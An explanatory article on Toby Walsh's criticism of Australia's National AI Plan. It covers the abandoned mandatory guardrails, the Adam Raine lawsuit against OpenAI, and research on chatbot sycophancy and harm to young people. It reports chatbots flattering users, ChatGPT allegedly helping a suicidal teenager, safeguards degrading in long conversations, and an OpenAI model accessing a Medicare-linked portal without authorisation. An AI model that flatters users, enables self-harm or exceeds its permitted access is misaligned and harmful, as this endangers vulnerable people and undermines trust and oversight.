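# Toby Walsh's criticism of Australia's AI safety plan

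## What Toby Walsh said, and the policy he was criticising

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney and a regular commentator in the Australian media. On 25 February 2026 he spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra, where politicians and public figures often address the national press. He argued that the federal government was failing to regulate AI and that young Australians would be harmed as a result. Twelve weeks earlier the government had released its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws to deal with most of AI's harms and adds a small AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. In 2024 the same Labor government had proposed ten stricter, legally binding duties for high-risk AI, which it called mandatory guardrails, but it dropped them in 2025.

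People in this debate use the word "guardrail" for two things. One is a limit that a company builds into its product, such as training a chatbot to refuse questions about suicide methods and give the number of a crisis line instead. The other is a legal duty on the company, such as having to test a system before selling it. Walsh means limits in the product when he says that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, should have had stronger guardrails, and he means the law when he says that Australia lacks them. He thinks companies will loosen the limits in their products whenever that is profitable, unless a law stops them.

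"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government similarly defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). None of the leading developers is Australian, so any duty the government places on them would have to apply to companies whose engineers and executives are mostly overseas.

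### Who makes AI policy, and what the plan does

Australia has no minister whose only job is AI. Tim Ayres, the minister for industry, innovation and science, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, share most of the work. Their department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department), wrote the National AI Plan and houses the AI Safety Institute. Elsewhere in government, the Attorney-General's Department handles copyright and privacy, the Treasury has reviewed consumer law, the Department of Home Affairs leads on national security, and the eSafety Commissioner enforces online safety law.

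The prime minister's department has also been involved since July 2026. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI within the department to advance national standards, which deal largely with data centres and the use of creative work. The office will draft the standards, and the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The states have input through National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. A new duty on AI companies still needs an Act of Parliament, unless an existing Act lets a regulator impose it.

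The policy that Walsh attacked in February predates that office. Its core is Action 7, "Mitigate harms", in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department starts from the premise that Australia's laws are already strong and largely technology-neutral, meaning that they are written for conduct or products in general and cover AI without naming it. For example, a seller breaks consumer law if it misleads customers, whether through a person or a chatbot. Each regulator therefore watches for AI harms in its own field and reports gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests advanced models and passes what it learns to ministers and regulators, and ministers change the law if a gap turns out to be real. The government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

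The policy is to act after a harm appears, or at least after a regulator foresees it. Under Action 7, the department lists eight lines of work. Much of the list consists of reviews and consultations on copyright, healthcare, software in medical devices and small clarifications to consumer law. It also includes some binding measures, including enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act and the criminalisation of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. But nothing in it requires a developer to show that a general-purpose AI system is safe before Australians start using it.

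Babak Abedin of Macquarie Business School was more positive about the plan than Walsh. In expert reactions that the science news service Scimex (2025) gathered on the day of the plan's release, he called it "important and overdue" and its three goals a sensible foundation, though he too wanted faster action.

### Walsh's background and the risks that worry him

According to *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*, the National Press Club of Australia's page advertising the address, Walsh is chief scientist of UNSW's AI Institute, a fellow of the Australian Academy of Science, and the author of several books on AI for general readers. He has worked on automated reasoning and machine learning.

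In February 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, named Walsh to a temporary expert group of twelve, alongside lawyers, computer scientists and specialists in intellectual property. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* describes the group's task as advising on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The group first met on 2 February, with a term to the end of June. Husic said it had the right mix of skills to "steer the formation of mandatory guardrails". When Walsh criticises the government for abandoning the guardrails, he is therefore defending work he was appointed to help with, which gives him both inside knowledge of the subject and a stake in it.

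The address was titled "AI, boom or doom". According to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), Walsh said that in hindsight the title should have been "boom AND doom", because his childhood dreams were becoming a reality that was both good and bad. He expects real gains in healthcare, education and other fields.

Walsh does not mainly mean human extinction when he speaks of doom. In February 2025 he wrote a widely republished essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, titled *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* and subtitled "I'm a professor of AI – and I'm not worried" (Walsh, 2025). He was responding to an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, that there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. Walsh answered that the usual scenarios, such as an attack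 on power grids or a designed pathogen, all require people to give AI systems agency, the ability to act in the world. Apart from agency, superintelligence did not greatly concern him. He argued that intelligence tends to bring humility, and that humanity already lives with a kind of superintelligence in its companies and institutions, which collectively know far more than any one person. Competition among them, he said, keeps that power in check.

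These are not strong reasons. The point about humility assumes that machines will share a trait of some clever people, and competition only restrains rivals that stay roughly matched. The exception for agency is also a big one, since "not worried" was Walsh's judgement about intelligence itself and gives little comfort about agents. He found it "especially troubling" that companies were already selling AI agents, and he called it very irresponsible to give AI agency over critical infrastructure. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation.

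He worries about harms closer to daily life. In the Big Issue, a magazine, he named a bursting AI bubble, lost jobs, deepfakes and misinformation. In the address, he added chatbots that harm mental health, AI companions that weaken people's ties to one another, and dangerous medical advice.

In his 2025 essay, Walsh wrote that AI's risks are "not new risks" and that he saw no reason why institutions could not adapt to them, as they had to earlier technologies. In his Press Club address a year later, he described new harms. The two positions are more consistent than they look, because the essay already called for regulation, on the model of cars and mobile phones, and praised the European Union for starting. He seems to have since lost confidence that Australia would do its share of the adapting.

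### The claims in the address

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, published one of the fuller reports. The report mixes several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Walsh's claim most relevant to the plan is that new harms need new laws. AAP's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI* (2026), a preview by the national newswire, reports his argument that nobody had thought of some of AI's harms when Australia's existing laws were written. His example was deepfake nudes, since Australia had to pass new laws to make distributing them a crime. He then asked what made Australia so special that it could have the benefits of AI without the kind of AI laws other countries were introducing.

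Walsh's example is a good one, but it supports the government's case almost as much as his. It shows that existing law can have gaps, but also that parliament filled a specific one once someone had found it, which is how the plan is supposed to work. Walsh and the ministers disagree about whether that is soon enough, or whether a general AI law should put duties on developers before people are harmed.

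Walsh complained that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation. He also said it no longer wanted to hear from outsiders, because it had cancelled the permanent AI Advisory Body that was meant to follow the temporary group. News of the cancellation had broken the day before he spoke. He asked why a government would refuse independent advice that experts gave free and in private. He said that he and his colleagues would now give it in public, which he was sure ministers would find "much more uncomfortable" than he would.

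Outsiders cannot easily check the "almost all" because the advice was private. "Ignored" is imprecise, at least on legislation, because the government proposed binding guardrails in September 2024, after the group had done its work, and then changed its mind. A spokesperson for the minister answered the other complaint in the ABC's report that day, *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms* (Burgess, 2026). The spokesperson said the AI Safety Institute would be able to test, monitor and advise on gaps in regulation, so the government need not rely "solely" on external expertise. That is a reason to have experts on staff, but it doesn't explain why the government could not have outside experts as well.

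Headlines focused on Walsh's warning about young people. He said he feared coming back in three or four years to say that "another generation of young Australians" had been sacrificed for the profits of Big Tech. He cited social media as a precedent, where in his view governments acted too late, and praised Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s as a real success. His main example was Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Walsh said chatbots are "designed to be sycophantic", meaning that they agree with and flatter their users, and that companies would earn less from a chatbot that challenged people or tried to keep conversations short.

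The argument combines three claims, which are that chatbots harm some young people, that the harm could affect a generation, and that Australian regulation would prevent much of it. A single case, however terrible, bears only on the first. The comparison with social media is a reason to take the second seriously but isn't evidence for it. The third depends on what the regulation would require of a company in California.

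Walsh said Australia invests too little in research generally and in AI particularly, where by his figures it spends several times less than Canada or Singapore. He wanted computing power, data and skilled people in Australia, "not in some data centre in Silicon Valley". The government largely agreed. Charlton had told a conference of business economists the day before that the country could not "sit back and lease someone else's brainpower". They differ over how much to spend, and there Walsh wants more support for AI rather than more restraint.

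Last, he said that large technology companies dominate the political conversation. He said they had brought their lobbying from Washington, London and Brussels to Canberra, and that the sector gave the political parties more than mining did at the last election. Donations and lobbying show that companies sought influence but do not establish that they gained it, and the reports of the speech do not link them to a decision such as the one to drop the guardrails. Walsh declared in his 2025 essay that he receives funding for one project from google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

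According to UNSW, he also criticised Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for earning about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He also criticised AI developers for training their models on copyrighted books, including his own, without consent or payment.

### A misattributed line, and the dates

The description of Australia's AI safety plan as not "much more than a single dot point" (a bullet point, in Australian usage) is often quoted alongside Walsh's criticism, but it comes from the headline of an article by Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, dated 6 March 2026. The article opens with Walsh's warning of the week before, which probably explains the confusion over both the author and the month. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, and Henry Fraser is a legal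 scholar at Queensland University of Technology. Their headline exaggerates a little, given the eight lines of work under Action 7. In the article, they criticise the government for having identified the difficulties of applying old laws to AI years earlier without dealing with them systematically.

Walsh kept his promise to advise in public. On 7 October 2026 he wrote in the Guardian that parliament's joint committee on AI should have put harder questions to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions.

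The main events run as follows.

- **February 2024:** Husic appoints the temporary expert group.
- **September 2024:** The government proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.
- **August 2025:** The government cancels the planned AI Advisory Body.
- **November 2025:** Ayres and Charlton announce the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.
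- **2 December 2025:** The Australian Government releases the National AI Plan, without the guardrails.
- **25 February 2026:** Walsh speaks at the National Press Club.
- **June 2026:** An OpenAI model gains unauthorised access to the Medicare data portal.
- **July 2026:** Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and sets up the Office of AI. In a joint release, Australian Government ministers outline AI safety priorities.
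- **September 2026:** The government orders a rapid review after OpenAI reports the June incident.
- **10 November 2026:** Albanese announces binding duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them.

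## Evidence that chatbots harm young people

Walsh's warning about young Australians depends on a chain of causes. Companies tune their chatbots to keep people talking, which makes the chatbots sycophantic. Users then have long, private conversations in which some vulnerable people become deluded, come to depend on the chatbot, or harm themselves.

The evidence for the middle steps of this chain is fairly good. Chatbots flatter people, people like it, and safety training becomes less reliable in long conversations. The last step is much less certain. Several teenagers have died after confiding in chatbots, but nobody knows how often a chatbot causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, and most of the careful experiments have studied adults.

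### Why chatbots flatter people

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days. It admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lawyers for Adam Raine's parents quote the admission in their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025. But OpenAI released that update two weeks after Raine died, so the admission helps explain how flattery arises but is weak evidence about the version he used.

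In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again.

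That supports Walsh's point about money, since a company that trains its chatbot to win approval or return visits will tend to get flattery whether or not anyone there wants it. His phrase "designed to be sycophantic" implies more intent than the evidence shows. Cheng's team found worse judgement about ordinary quarrels, which is a much less serious harm than psychosis or suicide.

### The death of Adam Raine

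Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a note, and took the place of people who might have helped him.

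Much of this is based on his chat records, which his parents found on his devices after his death. In the amended complaint, their lawyers say Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded that he was 16. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him.

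The flags matter more than the count of 1,275, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. If the lawyers are right about the flags, OpenAI had software that could detect a child in danger but had not connected it to anything that would interrupt the conversation or alert an adult. The same software also made a serious mistake by giving the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of zero.

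Other allegations have weaker support. The lawyers rely on press reports and former employees for the claim that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

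OpenAI denies responsibility. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court Adam's death was a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had broken its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

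The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous help on another occasion. A history of suicidal thoughts does not clear the company either, since a bad answer is most likely to hurt someone already at risk. The court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to this death and whether OpenAI should have prevented that.

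### Whether OpenAI removed safeguards

Walsh told the Press Club that he hoped the parents would win. According to Information Age, he said that OpenAI's own policy documents, "uncovered in the discovery phase of this trial", show that the company removed longstanding safeguards to encourage engagement. During discovery, each side must hand over evidence to the other.

Walsh was wrong about where the documents came from. OpenAI had published them itself. The main one is the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). Walsh's wording closely follows *News Alert* (2025), an unsigned press sheet promoting the parents' amended complaint. The sheet links to the public documents and does not mention discovery.

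He was partly right about what they contain. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the chatbot to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a line such as "I can't answer that". This included content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) instead told the model to let users in distress feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". A flat refusal would have denied Adam at least some of what his parents say ChatGPT gave him.

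But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still contains the rule "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm", along with a model answer that refuses to discuss methods. The press sheet is therefore wrong that OpenAI downgraded the rule in February 2025 to an instruction to take care. The parents' lawyers acknowledge the rule in their complaint and make a better point about its position. OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on risky situations, while telling the model that it should "never" quit a conversation about mental health.

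None of these documents gives engagement as the reason for the change. The lawyers infer it from the timing, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, and from the growth in Adam's use after February 2025. But a boy whose condition was getting worse might have used the chatbot more under any rules. There is also a humane reason for the change, since someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as rejection. OpenAI's text lists changing the subject as a mistake for the model to avoid. It is unclear how far the rules governed the product, because OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form.

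OpenAI's tests provide better evidence against it. GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. The second test also used harder material, so the drop doesn't reflect length alone. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is the best-documented step in Walsh's argument, and he could have made his case from it without the claim about discovery.

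### Where the lawsuits stand

No verdict has settled the matter. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), a judge granted a petition in early 2026 to coordinate 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge could take over. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December, including one concerning a 15-year-old boy.

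Most of the people in the early cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, five of which involve deaths. Adam Raine was 16 and another boy was 17, while the other three who died were 23, 26 and 48. The alleged victims therefore include young people, but the cases give no reason to think that only minors are at risk.

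In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also sued OpenAI over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states point to sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of manipulating users and building dependency. The eight suits share counsel and large identical passages, so they should count as one argument rather than eight separate findings.

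### The figure of 1.2 million

In his address Walsh also said that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The wording is OpenAI's, but the number is calculated from a percentage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have such conversations. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million. The Australian Psychological Society has published the same calculation, and a similar one for users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07 per cent, or 560,000 people). OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

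OpenAI finds these conversations using detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, which it calls taxonomies and developed with clinicians. It warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare conversations. For example, suppose that 1,000 of every million users discuss suicidal plans in a given week, and that the system finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds 999 false alarms, and more than half of the people it flags had not discussed suicidal plans. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate, which it described as an initial analysis that might change materially. The true number could be lower than 1.2 million, or higher if the system misses many people.

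Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. Many of its 800 million users will already be in distress and will tell the chatbot. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found in its 2020–22 mental health survey that about 3 per cent of people aged 16 to 85 had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviours in the previous year. To learn whether the chatbot made things worse, researchers would need to know what happened to distressed users after these conversations, and how similar people who did not use it fared.

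OpenAI gave no breakdown by age or country. Walsh said he knew that some of the 1.2 million are Australians because they or their families had contacted him. Some almost certainly are Australians, but the messages he quoted concerned a different problem. They came from people whom a chatbot had told they had "cracked the code", which sounds like delusion. Reports of his speech don't give their ages.

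The same OpenAI publication contains evidence that the problem is at least partly fixable. In more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the August version, according to OpenAI's automated scoring. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, much of the evidence in the Raine case concerns a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The improvements also came after the parents sued, which suggests that legal pressure can change a chatbot's design.

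### What studies have found

Surveys show that American teenagers use chatbots heavily. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64 per cent used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Common Sense Media (2025), an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers about AI companions for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 per cent had tried one and about half used them regularly. Around a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, though 80 per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

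In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in JAMA Network Open, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) found that about 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent said the advice had helped. Their answers are weak evidence that it did, particularly because chatbots tend to agree with people. Still, a blanket ban on chatbots discussing mental health would take away something many young people value.

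Randomised trials could provide stronger evidence, but they have not yet tested the claim that matters most to Walsh. In the best-known one, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with OpenAI and had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The participants who spent the most time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend with it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse, and the trial included no children.

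Better evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested their therapy chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Over four weeks, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among depressed participants who used it, and by less in the group on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard Adam Raine did not have, so the result is little evidence that an unsupervised general chatbot helps. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3 per cent credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so this is testimony, much like the emails Walsh receives.

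In a study for the journal Psychiatric Services, McBain and another team (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. As Fortune (2025) reported, the researchers asked single questions and attempted no "multiturn interaction", so they did not test the long conversations in which safeguards are weakest. One of them, Ateev Mehrotra, criticised chatbots for mostly responding to suicidal thoughts by telling people to call a hotline and doing nothing more, which is the opposite of the fault Adam's parents allege. If he is right, restoring the old refusals might protect some users but leave others without support.

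Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, came closer to imitating a real child. For *Fake Friend* (2025), they posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 responses harmful. The results show that a determined teenager could get dangerous answers in mid-2025. The 53 per cent is not an estimate of what an ordinary teenager would see, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out bad answers and the developer interface lacks some of the app's protections.

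The evidence on psychosis is mainly case reports. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients with colleagues. They found a few dozen whose notes described possible harm from chatbot use, most often worsening delusions. The true number could be a good deal higher, because clinicians may not have asked the other patients about chatbots. But these patients were already ill, and it is impossible to tell from the notes whether a chatbot started a delusion or worsened an existing one. A chatbot that agrees with everything could plausibly harm someone who is losing touch with reality, but it is not known how often this happens or whether it happens to teenagers in particular.

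### The comparison with social media

Walsh had been comparing chatbots to social media since at least 2025. In The Australian's *Experts alarmed over chatbot harm to teens*, he said social media "should've been a practice run" and urged politicians to look closely at banning companion chatbots. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several families suing chatbot companies, told the newspaper that she did not favour a ban but wanted companies to change how they do business.

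The comparison relies on the claim that social media has harmed young people, which is less settled than Walsh's speech implied. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2023), which advise the American government, reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt disagrees, arguing in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that averages hide larger effects on girls and heavy users, and that children who stay off social media still suffer when their peers socialise there.

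Experiments suggest that social media slightly harms adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and their wellbeing improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Such experiments cannot test Haidt's argument about whole peer groups, because only a few people leave at a time.

Courts have been more willing than scientists to find fault. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts concern what particular companies did to particular plaintiffs. A company can be liable for injuring one child even if its product has little effect on the average child, so a win for the Raines against OpenAI would not show that its chatbot harms young people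 on average.

The comparison with social media is therefore weak as a prediction. Chatbots could also be more dangerous than social media, because they answer one person in private, where no friend or stranger will see that something is wrong, or less dangerous, because their makers can retrain them within weeks and have them direct a child to help.

The comparison is stronger as an argument about timing. Researchers have studied social media for well over a decade and still disagree about the size of the harm, while the children in the early studies have grown up. If Australia waits for stronger proof about chatbots, it may wait just as long. That is a good reason to require modest precautions now, such as testing long conversations before release and alerting a person when a child appears to be in danger, but a weaker reason for a ban, which would also take chatbots away from the young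 people they help.

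## The mandatory guardrails: how they would have worked and why they were dropped

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten legal duties, including testing AI before release. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, launched the consultation (Abbott, *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, 2024). It lasted a month, and by mid-October the government had published 275 submissions (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024).

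*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, details the mandatory guardrails. After earlier consultations, the department had concluded that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". Fifteen months later, in the National AI Plan, the government called largely the same laws strong and based its policy on them.

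### Which AI would have counted as high-risk

The guardrails would have covered any AI system that an organisation put to a high-risk use. To decide whether a use was high-risk, the organisation would have considered possible harm to people's human rights, physical or mental health, and legal position. It would also have considered harm to groups of people and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Then it would have judged how severe and widespread the harm was likely to be.

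In the department's workplace examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects people's access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records probably would not be. A rostering system might be high-risk, depending, for example, on whether it ignored employees' caring duties.

The European Union, and Canada in a draft law, listed high-risk uses instead, and the department asked whether Australians would prefer a list. A list is easier for a business to follow, while general principles can cover a use nobody had thought of when parliament passed the law. But under principles alone, two companies might classify the same software differently, and each would have a reason to decide its own product was low-risk.

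The guardrails would also have covered general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, however people used them. The department reasoned that nobody could foresee every use, and that by the time a harm was foreseeable it might be too late to prevent it. It proposed to include all such models, but asked whether to cover only those whose training took more than a set number of calculations, perhaps 10^25 or 10^26. Developers would have had to test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell the government when they trained the largest and potentially most dangerous ones.

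These models are the most relevant to Walsh's warning about young people. The department was already aware of this kind of harm and cited the case of a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. The guardrails would have required OpenAI to look for such risks, reduce them, test the result and keep records that a regulator could demand, but they would not have specified how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. The technical standards, and how strictly the regulator enforced the guardrails, would have determined whether OpenAI tested long conversations, where its safeguards were weakest.

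### What the duties meant for software that ranks job applicants

The department divided the duties between an AI system's developer and its "deployer", the organisation that uses the system to provide a product or service. Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. Their duties would have been roughly as follows.

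| Guardrail | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its governance policies, its plan for complying and who is responsible | Publish who oversees the program in use |
| 2. Risk management | Look for foreseeable harms, such as ranking women lower, and reduce them | Follow the developer's instructions and watch for new risks |
| 3. Data | Check the quality and origin of the CVs used in training, and store them securely | Do the same for any data it adds, such as its own past hiring decisions |
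| 4. Testing | Test the program before sale, for example on different groups of applicants, and keep monitoring it | Monitor the rankings |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the program so that a person can understand its output and intervene | Train recruiters to judge the rankings and overrule them |
| 6. Informing people | Build in labels for AI-generated content, which matters little here | Tell applicants that AI is helping to decide |
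| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Set up a way for applicants to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the program's data, limits and risks to the employer | Report failures to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keep documents on design, training and testing | Keep records of how it uses the program |
| 10. Proof of compliance | Assess the program against the guardrails before anyone uses it | Possibly arrange a new assessment after retraining or changing it |

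The department cited a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program because it favoured men. Such discrimination is already unlawful in Australia, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her or how it ranked the men. The duties to inform applicants, handle complaints and keep records would have helped her find out, and testing before sale might have prevented the discrimination.

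A narrower duty to inform people remains. According to the Australian Government, from 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make about people and what personal information they use. An applicant who reads an employer's policy will learn that it uses such software, but not whether anyone tested it.

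The tenth guardrail was a weak point in the proposal. The department had not decided who would carry out the assessments, and one possibility was that developers would do it themselves. A company that had done too little testing could then have certified its own work, at least until a regulator asked for the records.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources considered three legal routes. The least disruptive was to amend existing laws one at a time, since businesses and regulators already know them. However, many of those laws apply only to the organisation that uses an AI system, so the employer in the example might have gained new duties while the software company gained none. The department also expected this route to be slow and to leave gaps between sectors.

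Another option was framework legislation, in which parliament would have defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. The definitions would have had no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would have enforced the guardrails with their existing powers, so penalties would have varied across the economy.

A standalone AI Act would have placed the duties directly on developers and deployers, under an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. If another law already met the standard, as the rules for medical devices might, that law could have taken precedence. The main drawbacks were the time and money needed to set up a regulator, and the risk of duplicating other laws if parliament drafted the exceptions badly.

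The department did not choose an option, but its analysis favoured an AI Act, the only option that would have covered developers across the whole economy. Walsh also wants an AI Act, and a Senate committee recommended one in November 2024. The government replied in April 2026 without mentioning the guardrails. Its National AI Plan is closest to the option of amending existing laws one at a time, but it omits the guardrails those amendments would have contained.

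### How the government changed its mind

In December 2024, while Husic was still minister, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, for ways to raise Australia's productivity. Data and digital technology was one of five subjects he gave it. After Labor won the May 2025 election, Husic lost his place in the ministry in a dispute over how the party's factions divided ministerial posts. Tim Ayres replaced him.

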